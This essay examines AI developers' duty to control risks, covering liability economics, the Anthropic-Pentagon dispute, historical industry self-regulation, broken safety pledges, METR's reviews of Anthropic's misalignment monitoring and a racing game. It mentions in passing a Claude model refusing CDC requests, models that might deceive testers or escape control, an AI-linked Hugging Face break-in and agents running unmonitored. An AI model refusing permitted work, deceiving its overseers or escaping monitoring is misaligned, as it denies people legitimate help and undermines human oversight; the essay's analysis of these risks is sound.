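People who create a danger to others generally have to control it. Someone who digs a pit beside a footpath should put a fence around it, whether or not the town has a rule about pits. Similarly, a developer that trains a model capable of helping someone make a pathogen has created a danger, and most of the people it endangers had no say in the decision to train it.

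In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders, who spent three years on safety teams at OpenAI, turns this idea into a rule that nobody should impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence that the benefits are greater. Since any estimate could be wrong, he suggests that the benefits might need to be ten times the harms, and he wants independent people to review the case. Before the first nuclear test, physicists could address the fear that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere by calculating that it wouldn't, but no theory of AI allows such a calculation. He thinks the best realistic evidence is a safety argument that scientists broadly accept, combined with testing. Where a catastrophe is possible, he considers it unacceptable to patch a dangerous behavior without understanding it, because the model may have many similar problems.

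A developer rarely causes a disaster by itself. If a terrorist uses a model to make a weapon, it was the terrorist who chose to kill people. That choice matters a great deal for blame, but much less for deciding who should take precautions beforehand. A pharmacist who leaves the morphine unlocked has neglected a duty, even if the thief is far guiltier. Still, almost any useful tool can help a criminal with something, and a developer has less of an obligation when its model adds little to what the criminal could already do.

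Developers also profit from a dangerous technology, and it seems unfair for a company to keep the earnings while strangers bear the risk. But customers benefit too, and this argument would place no obligation on a developer that gave its model away, even though free, downloadable models are the hardest to control. Profit is a better reason to make developers pay for safety work than to put them in charge of it, and it may even be a reason not to leave them in charge. Saunders wants people without a conflict of interest to take part in risky decisions, and he doubts that people who have spent years building something and making it safe can think critically about what might still go wrong.

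### Knowledge and control

A developer knows more about its model than anyone else, because it chose the training methods and has seen failures it never published. But it may still know very little. Arbel and colleagues point out that models learn abilities their designers never programmed, some of which surprise even the developers. For example, ChatGPT's developers trained it to work with language, and people later discovered that it could play chess well.

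But outsiders usually know even less, and a company that can't predict what its model will do has a reason to test it more carefully. The objection is stronger for consequences. Intelligence agencies know more than a developer about who might attempt an attack, and doctors know more about what an epidemic would do to hospitals. A developer's knowledge therefore gives it a duty to test its models and tell others what it finds, but doesn't make it the best judge of every consequence.

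Developers also make decisions that the public never sees. They alone decide what goes into a model's training, when training stops, and what the model may do inside the company before release. A model can cause harm during that period, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, before anyone outside the company knows it exists. Companies also use their models for AI research, and there is little public data on whether human reviewers can keep up with the results.

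Until a law requires AI companies to admit inspectors, only the companies can do this work. They may have this control only because no such law exists, which is a good argument for passing one. But inspectors wouldn't remove the companies' duty, as the case of Boeing's MCAS software showed.

The last main argument is that developers can act before any law. A company can postpone a release today, while a legislature may need years to require the same thing. The usual objection is that one company's restraint doesn't bind its rivals, so a careful company may fall behind a careless one. That will sometimes be true, but it is also the excuse that Dennis Thompson rejected, that someone else would have done it anyway. Many precautions also barely reduce a company's lead. Refusing to help people make pathogens, for example, loses very few customers. Saunders asks any company that claims to be in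 a race to check how close its rivals are and to write down in advance when it would stop.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, a party lawyers often call the least-cost avoider. The principle applies regardless of who is morally to blame or who started the trouble. Bearing the loss gives that party a reason to take precautions, which keeps the combined cost to society of accidents and their prevention as low as possible.

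Suppose a model has a 1% chance of contributing to a disaster that would do $20 billion of damage. The developer could cut that chance to 0.2% by spending $50 million on tests and safeguards. The expected damage would fall from $200 million to $40 million, a saving of more than three times what the developer spent. If hospitals and police would have to spend $500 million for the same reduction, the developer is the least-cost avoider.

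The developer may still decide not to spend the money, because a company can't pay more than it has. If it could pay only $5 billion, it would treat the disaster as a $5 billion loss.

| | Loss if the disaster happens | Expected loss without precautions | Expected loss with precautions | Saving | Worth $50 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $20 billion | $200 million | $40 million | $160 million | Yes |
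| A company that can pay only $5 billion | $5 billion | $50 million | $10 million | $40 million | No |

The precautions would pay for themselves only if the company could pay at least $6.25 billion in damages. Larger disasters widen the gap between what the precautions save society and what they save the company. If the damage were $2 trillion, the same precautions would save society an expected $16 billion but still save this company only $40 million.

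Even a company that could pay the full $20 billion might skip the precautions if it expected to escape liability. The precautions would be worth $50 million to the company only if it thought there was at least a 31% chance that a court would trace the disaster to its model and make it pay. The chance may be lower than that when several companies supplied the model, the materials and the laboratory.

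The economic argument implies that developers should take the precautions, but it also explains why a company that cares only about money might not. A developer that spends the $50 million anyway accepts an obligation beyond its financial interest.

Developers won't be the least-cost avoiders for every harm. A company that sells synthetic DNA can check its orders for dangerous sequences, which may be cheaper than training a model to recognize every disguised question about them. Calabresi's test therefore has to be applied to each precaution separately, and it may assign some to the DNA company and others to the developer. But only the developer can take precautions during training and internal testing, so the test assigns those to the developer.

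### Acting while the law catches up

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) described a problem with controlling any new technology, now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Social media is an example. In 2006, a few small companies could have redesigned their products cheaply, but hardly anyone knew what to ask for. Twenty years later, Meta was fighting state governments over features that billions of people used.

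The dilemma supports developer duty because a developer is present during the early period, when change is easy. Being present early doesn't give the developer foresight, however. Collingridge advised preferring choices that are easy to correct later. For example, an AI company might run a new model on its own computers for the first year, so that it can still withdraw the model, before letting anyone download it.

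The rapid progress of AI makes waiting for a law riskier. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced a measure called the time horizon. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) defined it as the time people typically take to complete tasks at which a model has a 50% success rate. To calculate it, they timed people with relevant expertise on the same tasks. In November 2026 METR estimated that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*).

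Nearly 26 months passed between the Grand Canyon collision and the Federal Aviation Act of 1958. At METR's rate, AI time horizons would double about seven times in that period. If a model could handle one-hour tasks at the time of an accident, its successors could handle tasks of 128 hours, or just over three working weeks, when the law passed. Even the eight months Congress took to respond to the poisonous medicine of 1937 would allow more than two doublings.

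This doesn't mean AI would become 128 times as dangerous. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal units, unlike a thermometer, on which each extra degree Celsius means the same amount of extra heat. An extra doubling might therefore add a lot of danger or almost none. METR's tasks are also mostly about software. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers, and warns that it may be less general than it looks. The rate could also change long before 26 months had passed.

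A law that requires companies to test their most capable models for dangerous abilities would still apply after seven doublings, although one that listed the tests might be useless. The calculation shows only that legislators who start work after an accident will probably be regulating very different models by the time they finish. Companies' own safety rules can go out of date just as fast, but companies can revise them in days.

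### When there may be no second chance

Aviation rules could come late because regulators could still fix the problem after each crash. If the first AI catastrophe is an epidemic that kills a large part of the population, or a model that permanently escapes human control, later rules may be worthless. Saunders therefore fears the consequences of action more than those of inaction when a failure might be unrecoverable. Ordinary cost-benefit reasoning is a poor guide in such cases because it allows for some mistakes on the assumption that people can learn from them and do better.

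Matthew Barnett would answer that dangers usually appear on a small scale first, as one did in the Hugging Face break-in. If most failures follow this pattern, a society that responds well to small ones may never face a large one.

This is plausible for many kinds of failure, but epidemics are a hard case. Their size depends heavily on how easily the pathogen spreads, which may have little to do with how serious the original mistake was. The same weak safeguard might contribute to ten deaths or ten million. A model that hides its aims is another hard case, for the same reason that it would be hard to learn from its close calls as aviation does.

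Even if Barnett is right about the warnings, developers will usually see them first. A model that tries to deceive its testers will most likely do so in the company's own tests, and the rest of society can learn from this only if the company recognizes the problem and reports it. The hope that small AI failures will give warning before large ones therefore depends on developers, so they have a duty to disclose the problems they find as well as fix them.

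### Ability doesn't confer authority

The main argument against developer responsibility is that being able to prevent a harm doesn't give a company the right to decide how much of it other people should accept. A surgeon knows far more than a patient about an operation, but the patient decides whether to have it. The surgeon's knowledge creates a duty to operate well and explain the risks honestly. When a technology endangers everyone, the public is in the patient's position, and it can consent or refuse only through institutions such as legislatures and courts. Voters who think a legislator has accepted too much risk can remove that legislator, a power they don't have over a chief executive.

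Saunders accepts much of this, although he also asks a lot of developers. He thinks anyone making a high-risk decision should seek authority that is as broad and legitimate as circumstances allow. He criticizes the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, for keeping its work secret from most of Congress. When a risk affects the whole world, he would ideally include people from other countries and ask the public directly. At OpenAI, he was uncomfortable that the chief executive had the main say over whether a model was safe enough to release and could override the company's safety advisers.

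But a company doesn't need a public mandate to avoid doing harm. A surgeon may refuse an operation that seems too dangerous, even if the patient wants it. The objection is stronger when a developer decides that a risk to other people is acceptable than when it decides to hold something back. Holding back can hurt people too, as delays to new drugs after 1962 may have done, so a company shouldn't assume that refusal is safe. Still, strangers have a stronger claim not to be endangered by a company than to be sold its products.

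Refusing to sell is more like governing when the customer is a government that has come to depend on the product. The largest dispute so far between an AI developer and a state was about this.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

American intelligence and defense agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the Defense Department always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025, the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

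At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said other suppliers had never raised them, and he set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If the company refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its models without the restrictions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and forbade any company that did business with the military to do any business with Anthropic.

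The government's best argument was about accountability. The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government on appeal. Joel Thayer, a lawyer there, thought a company could decline the government's business but couldn't become embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations." No commander would want to call a company for permission during a battle, but Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, said in a court declaration that its leaders had told the department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits.

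The worry that a developer's safeguards could get in the way of public work also had some basis. In 2025 an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and the court found no evidence of malice and none that the agency was unhappy with the result.

Anthropic's case was partly technical. Amodei told the department that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. He also argued that AI made forms of surveillance possible that existing law wasn't written to address. He acknowledged in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions* that choosing contractors was the department's "prerogative", and he had offered to help it move to another supplier.

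The court record also weakens the claim that Anthropic could interfere with military operations. The two limits existed only in the contract. After delivering a model, Anthropic couldn't see the department's questions, change the model or shut it down. The department also tested each new version before using it. Officials eventually conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other model whose inner workings are opaque. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally designated the company a threat, Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract.

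Two courts then reached opposite conclusions under different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it. She blocked the government-wide ban and the order to military contractors, but confirmed that the department could choose any AI supplier it liked. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found no retaliation and worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority also thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would change Claude's design so that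 Claude would not do work the contract allowed.

The appeals judges disagreed mainly about whether a company can be a "supply chain risk" without meaning any harm. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority considered the company's conduct regardless of its motives. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that Congress wrote the law to stop "nefarious actors" who use deception, which wouldn't include a supplier openly enforcing its contract. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Samuel Morse thinks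 a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

Whatever the courts decide, Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance raise different moral questions. The weapons limit rested on a judgment about what the model could do reliably, which a developer knows best. A company that thinks its product will kill the wrong people has a duty to say so and a good reason not to supply it for that purpose. The surveillance limit depended more on the view that the law was out of date. Anthropic was entitled to refuse as a matter of conscience, but knowing how to train a model doesn't give a company special authority over how a democracy should balance security and privacy.

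The power Anthropic gained by refusing depended on whether the department could go elsewhere. Amodei (2026) noted in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic had been the first frontier company to put its models on the government's classified networks, so replacing it took time. But in September, Brandi Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department was close to doing so. Several months of dependence could matter a great deal in a war, but they don't give a company a permanent veto. If every leading developer had imposed the same limits, the companies would have come much closer to setting military policy.

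People who admire Anthropic's limits might not accept a company they distrust having the same power. Another developer might, for example, forbid the government to use its model to investigate that developer. But leaving the decision to accountable institutions doesn't settle what a company should do when those institutions disagree, as the executive and a federal judge did here. The government could have moved to another supplier, which would have respected both its own authority and the company's right to refuse. Instead, it went much further and punished the company. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Anthropic gave the appeals court evidence that customers might cancel contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The prospect of such losses may make other developers less willing to refuse something dangerous.

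### What individual researchers owe

If a company has an obligation, some of its employees must carry it out. A researcher who discovers that a model has a dangerous ability may be the only person who can report it before the release. But most researchers can't stop a release alone, so their duties are usually to tell the truth about what they find, object when necessary, and refuse work they believe is seriously wrong.

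Saunders suggests that researchers ask themselves whether their employer is withholding information from them, ignoring alternatives or making bad decisions that nobody corrects. He thinks leaving is the safest default when researchers can no longer uphold their principles. One of his examples is the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who left the Manhattan Project once it was clear that Germany wouldn't get the bomb. Other scientists stayed and signed a petition asking President Truman to offer Japan terms of surrender before using the weapon, but the petition never reached him.

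Leaving can make a company less careful, however, because the people who object most strongly are often the first to go. Saunders's account supports this. He and several colleagues had argued against releasing OpenAI's most dangerous systems unless the company could reduce the risk, and many or all of those colleagues later left. Staying also has a drawback if management ignores the objectors and cites their presence as evidence that it takes safety seriously.

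Researchers can speak more freely if speaking doesn't ruin them. When Saunders resigned, departing employees could lose valuable shares under OpenAI's exit agreements if they criticized the company. OpenAI took steps to undo this after the agreements became public. Researchers can also act together without resigning, as some OpenAI and Google employees did when they filed a brief supporting Anthropic, a competitor of their employers, in its case against the Defense Department.

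## When developers govern themselves: the record and the pull of competition

Developers can have a duty to keep the public safe and still fail to do so. Scientists and companies have tried self-governance before, with results ranging from impressive to slightly worse than having none. Three of those attempts help predict how far AI companies can be trusted to govern themselves.

### The biologists who stopped

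In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA out of one organism and splice it into another. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumors in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, heard about the plan and called to ask what would happen if the bacteria got out. Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to hold off on experiments that gave bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, or that spliced in DNA from animal viruses. The signers couldn't enforce the request, but as far as anyone knows, everybody complied.

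About 150 people, most of them biologists, met the following February at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the estimated danger. Riskier experiments would need better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them, and a few would have to wait. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned these ideas into guidelines. A laboratory that broke them could lose its federal grants, but private companies didn't have to follow the guidelines.

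Nobody has documented an epidemic or other public health disaster caused by an escaped gene-splicing experiment, and NIH began loosening the rules in 1978. The precautions may not explain the absence of disasters, since most biologists came to think the original danger was small. But they couldn't have known that in 1974, and the pause delayed most experiments by only months.

Competition put the rules under strain. In early 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, was racing a group at Harvard to copy the rat gene for insulin. *Science* later reported that the team had used a piece of carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified, then destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved one. By then Herbert Boyer, who worked at the same university and had signed the 1974 letter, had co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that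 scientists should work out rules with the public early, while most of them still work for publicly funded institutions. He warned that it would be too late once corporate scientists dominated the field, as they already do in frontier AI.

Nearly everyone at Asilomar also wanted the research to continue. The organizers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, and Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists were making public policy in private. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the research at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents studied it. The panel let it go ahead with a few extra precautions.

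### The nuclear operators and the chemical companies

After the accident at Three Mile Island, American utilities realized that one company's mistake could shut down everyone's reactors. In December 1979 they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that ran a nuclear plant joined. Joseph Rees explains how INPO worked in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

INPO sends inspectors, some on loan from other utilities, to watch how people work at each plant, and then grades the plant. The public doesn't see the grades, but at an annual meeting in the 1980s, INPO's president began revealing them to the chief executives. The industry was small and the executives all knew one another, so the head of a badly run plant felt strong pressure when his peers learned its grade.

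Peer pressure didn't work on every company. INPO had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, and its owner, Philadelphia Electric, had done little. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the company's board a scathing letter about its management, and the two top executives soon left. According to Rees, peer pressure worked partly because executives knew a federal agency could close their plants.

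Unplanned emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two in the early 1990s. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was tightening its own requirements over the same period, so the drop wasn't due to INPO, the industry's own safety body, alone. Neither organization caught every serious problem. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure.

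The chemical industry had a similar reason to cooperate. In December 1984 a leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. In 1988 the main American trade association made a program called Responsible Care a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes of practice on matters such as pollution and emergency planning. But they assessed their own progress, no outsider had to check it, and the association didn't expel companies that fell short.

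Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the program in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed about 3,600 plants from 1987 to 1996 and compared each plant's toxic emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. Members were dirtier than nonmembers to begin with, and they improved more slowly after the program started. Emissions were falling across the industry, so a member could truthfully advertise its progress while lagging behind nonmembers.

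Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger reached a similar conclusion in 2013, estimating that participation raised a plant's pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the program. But in a companion study, they found that participation cut accidents by roughly two-thirds. The results probably differ because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while pollution mostly harms the neighbors.

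Self-regulation worked for the biologists and the reactor operators because others could see what they were doing, and because they could lose a grant, a job or an operating license for ignoring the rules. Members of Responsible Care graded themselves and had little to fear from a bad grade. Competition also mattered. Most utilities in the 1980s were local monopolies, so a company could share its best safety methods without losing customers. The biologists did compete for discoveries, and the breach in San Francisco came from one of the most intense of those competitions.

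AI companies are partly in the same position as the utilities, since a disaster at one would probably lead to regulation of them all. In other respects they're more like the chemical companies. They compete for the same customers, researchers and investors, the worst accidents would hurt outsiders most, and no American agency has the power over them that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had over Peach Bottom.

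### What AI companies promised

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies pledged to write such frameworks. They also agreed to set limits on severe risks and, in the extreme case, not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks within those limits. Most frameworks commit the company to having stronger safeguards ready before a model acquires a dangerous ability.

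The table shows what became of some of the best-known promises.

| Promise | What happened |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023: stronger safeguards for a model that might help people make biological weapons | Kept in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, before the company was sure the model needed them, but with a long gap in coverage |
| Anthropic, 2023: stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind | Dropped in February 2026 |
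| OpenAI, 2023: a fifth of the computing power it had secured for research on controlling superintelligent AI | Not kept; Fortune reported that the team never got it, and OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 |
| OpenAI, 2023: set safeguards for high-risk models | Weakened in April 2025, when OpenAI said it might relax them if a rival released a similar model without them |
| Google, 2023: a public safety report with each significant release | About three weeks late for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 |
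| xAI, 2025: a finished safety framework by May | Published three months late |

The companies mostly kept promises that put them at little disadvantage to rivals, and gave up the ones that could have set them far back. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time in February 2026 that it made little sense to bind the company alone while competitors pushed ahead. His reason is honest, but the promise Anthropic gave up was supposed to matter when competitors were pushing ahead.

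A company can break a promise it means to keep. Anthropic's filters for biological weapons didn't run on its contractors' conversations with its models from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The public knows this because Anthropic disclosed it in its August *Risk Report* (2026). In the same report, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (models with aims their developers didn't intend) from "very low" to "low". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company with publishing alarming facts it could have kept quiet. The lapses he lists include agents that ran unmonitored and unrestricted with access to sensitive resources. A company that discloses such failures looks worse than one that doesn't, so judging developers by the failures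 they disclose would reward those that stay silent.

Developers also decide whether their own limits apply. OpenAI had pledged to pause development at "critical", the highest level of danger in its framework, until it could build better controls. After the Hugging Face break-in, several outside experts thought the models involved might have reached that level. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that OpenAI hadn't confirmed whether they had. The company did shut down, encrypt and lock away the unreleased model. In September it released GPT-6 Astra, which it rated "critical" for cybersecurity. The release was consistent with the pledge only if the new safeguards were good enough, and OpenAI itself judged whether they were.

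Anthropic revised two of its thresholds between its February and August risk reports, one for models that automate AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. Companies should revise such thresholds as they learn. But when the same company sets a threshold, measures its own models against it and can rewrite it, outsiders have trouble telling whether it changed the threshold because it learned something or to make it easier to meet.

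### Letting outsiders in

Outside assessors are meant to solve this problem. METR has reviewed Anthropic's claims about its own safety since October 2025. That month, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the risk from misaligned models as very low but "not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report with reviews by METR and its own staff, as practice for obligations it expected to take on later.

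The later reviews criticized Anthropic's reasoning more than its conclusions. In a February 2026 report, the company judged that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed, but mostly because of later evidence, and would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of its own staff, and had counted one person's missing answer as a "no".

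In its August 2026 report, Anthropic argued that its models probably couldn't do much in secret, that the misalignment it knew about would do little harm, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that its monitoring would probably catch much of what remained. On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They again accepted that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that the company's methods would notice if the risk were higher. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the public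 evidence did.

If METR is right, the reassurance has an expiry date, because Anthropic is working hard to make its models more capable.

For this review, METR had only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the result, but it made no redactions. Seven weeks earlier, METR (2026) had published an unpaid, pre-release assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1. For that assessment, METR had ten business days with the model, scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could then review and edit METR's summary.

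Outside evaluators got better terms that autumn. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR would get access much like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and desks. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, on narrower terms. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced an arrangement with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Both companies had publicly committed to work with independent auditors or evaluators in September, when several developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

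| Assessment | What the assessors could see | What the company could do to the findings |
|---|---|---|
| METR on Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | The model for ten business days, test scores, a questionnaire, one interview | Review and edit the summary |
| METR on Anthropic's August risk report, October 2026 | The internal version of the report | Veto or redact |
| METR inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | Roughly what an employee can see | Redact some sensitive information, but not veto |
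| Four assessors inside OpenAI, from November 2026 | What falls within each one's agreed scope | Redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Boero (2026) stresses in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that giving up the veto is the important change. But redaction still matters a good deal. In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The report says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and say that evidence had been redacted, so readers have a verdict from a credible source but can't check most of the reasoning.

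Even so, the public learned of a doubt that Anthropic had left out of its public account. In August the company had said that AI was speeding up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version gave a best estimate of just under two times, but added that exceeding two was plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe in July had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

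Some critics think none of this amounts to oversight. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, too many personal ties to the people it assesses, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Such ties can lead to regulatory capture, though METR's published criticisms are the best evidence that this hasn't happened so far.

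The point about authority is harder to answer. Dario Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but a developer can send its evaluators home, which a bank can't do with its supervisors. METR can embarrass Anthropic, much as INPO embarrassed the utilities, but INPO had the Nuclear Regulatory Commission behind it and METR has no equivalent. METR also can't embarrass a developer that never lets it in. Its best answer to that so far is the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but each of those companies chose to take part.

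### Why a careful company may still speed up

Suppose two AI developers, A and B, each choose between being careful and going fast. In the table, the first number in each cell is what A gets and the second is what B gets, counting everything that matters to the companies, including their own safety.

| | B is careful | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A goes fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

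If company B is careful, company A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by going fast. A therefore does better by going fast whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So they both go fast and get 2 each, though each would have got 3 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither company is reckless or wrong about the danger.

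Now suppose a government imposes a penalty of 2 on any company that goes fast.

| | B is careful | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **A goes fast** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

With the penalty, if B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 2 by going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 1 by being careful and 0 by going fast. Being careful is therefore better for each company whatever the other does, so both are careful, each gets 3, and neither is penalized. This is why a company that is racing today can sincerely want a law against racing.

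Whether a penalty deters a company depends on both its size and how often violations are caught. Going fast gains a company 1, so the penalty has to average more than 1 per violation. If inspectors caught only 40% of violations, a penalty of 2 would average 0.8, and the company would still gain by going fast. Inspectors would have to catch more than half, which is the practical case for letting assessors see what happens inside a company.

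The penalty also has to apply to both developers. If it applies only to A, B still goes fast, and A gets 1 instead of the 2 it would get in an unregulated race. American companies make this argument about China.

Companies that expect to keep competing can sometimes stay careful without a penalty for carelessness. Each could promise to be careful for as long as the other is. A company that broke the promise would gain 1 immediately but lose 1 in every later round, so keeping it is the better choice if the chance of another round is always above one half. This works only if developers can see what their rivals are doing and believe there will be more rounds, but many fear that AI will soon start designing its own successors and put the leader out of reach.

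Amodei thinks the payoffs can change. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which responsible companies attract better staff and more customers, so others copy them. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and finds that those companies then take much more interest in those practices. In the game, care would be the better choice even without a law if it brought a company extra benefits worth more than 1. That seems plausible for publishing a risk report or admitting evaluators, but much less so for giving up a lead, which no recruit can make up for. Amodei also admits that a company has the most influence on its rivals when it's ahead, but that being ahead speeds up the race.

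The game includes only the companies' payoffs, not anyone else's. Competitors who agree to restrain themselves may be protecting the public or exploiting it, which is why such agreements are suspect under antitrust law. Amodei (2026) notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some useful forms of coordination between developers are legally difficult and would need the government's support.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

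On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve too fast for people to understand or control it. Industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time", but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone down together. The signers therefore asked the American government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

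Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted 1,134 signers on the first day, and the total soon reached about 1,200. The signers included Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google. Their personal comments were often blunter than the statement. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate".

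OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Meta's chief scientist had signed the statement, but the company declined to comment, according to ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

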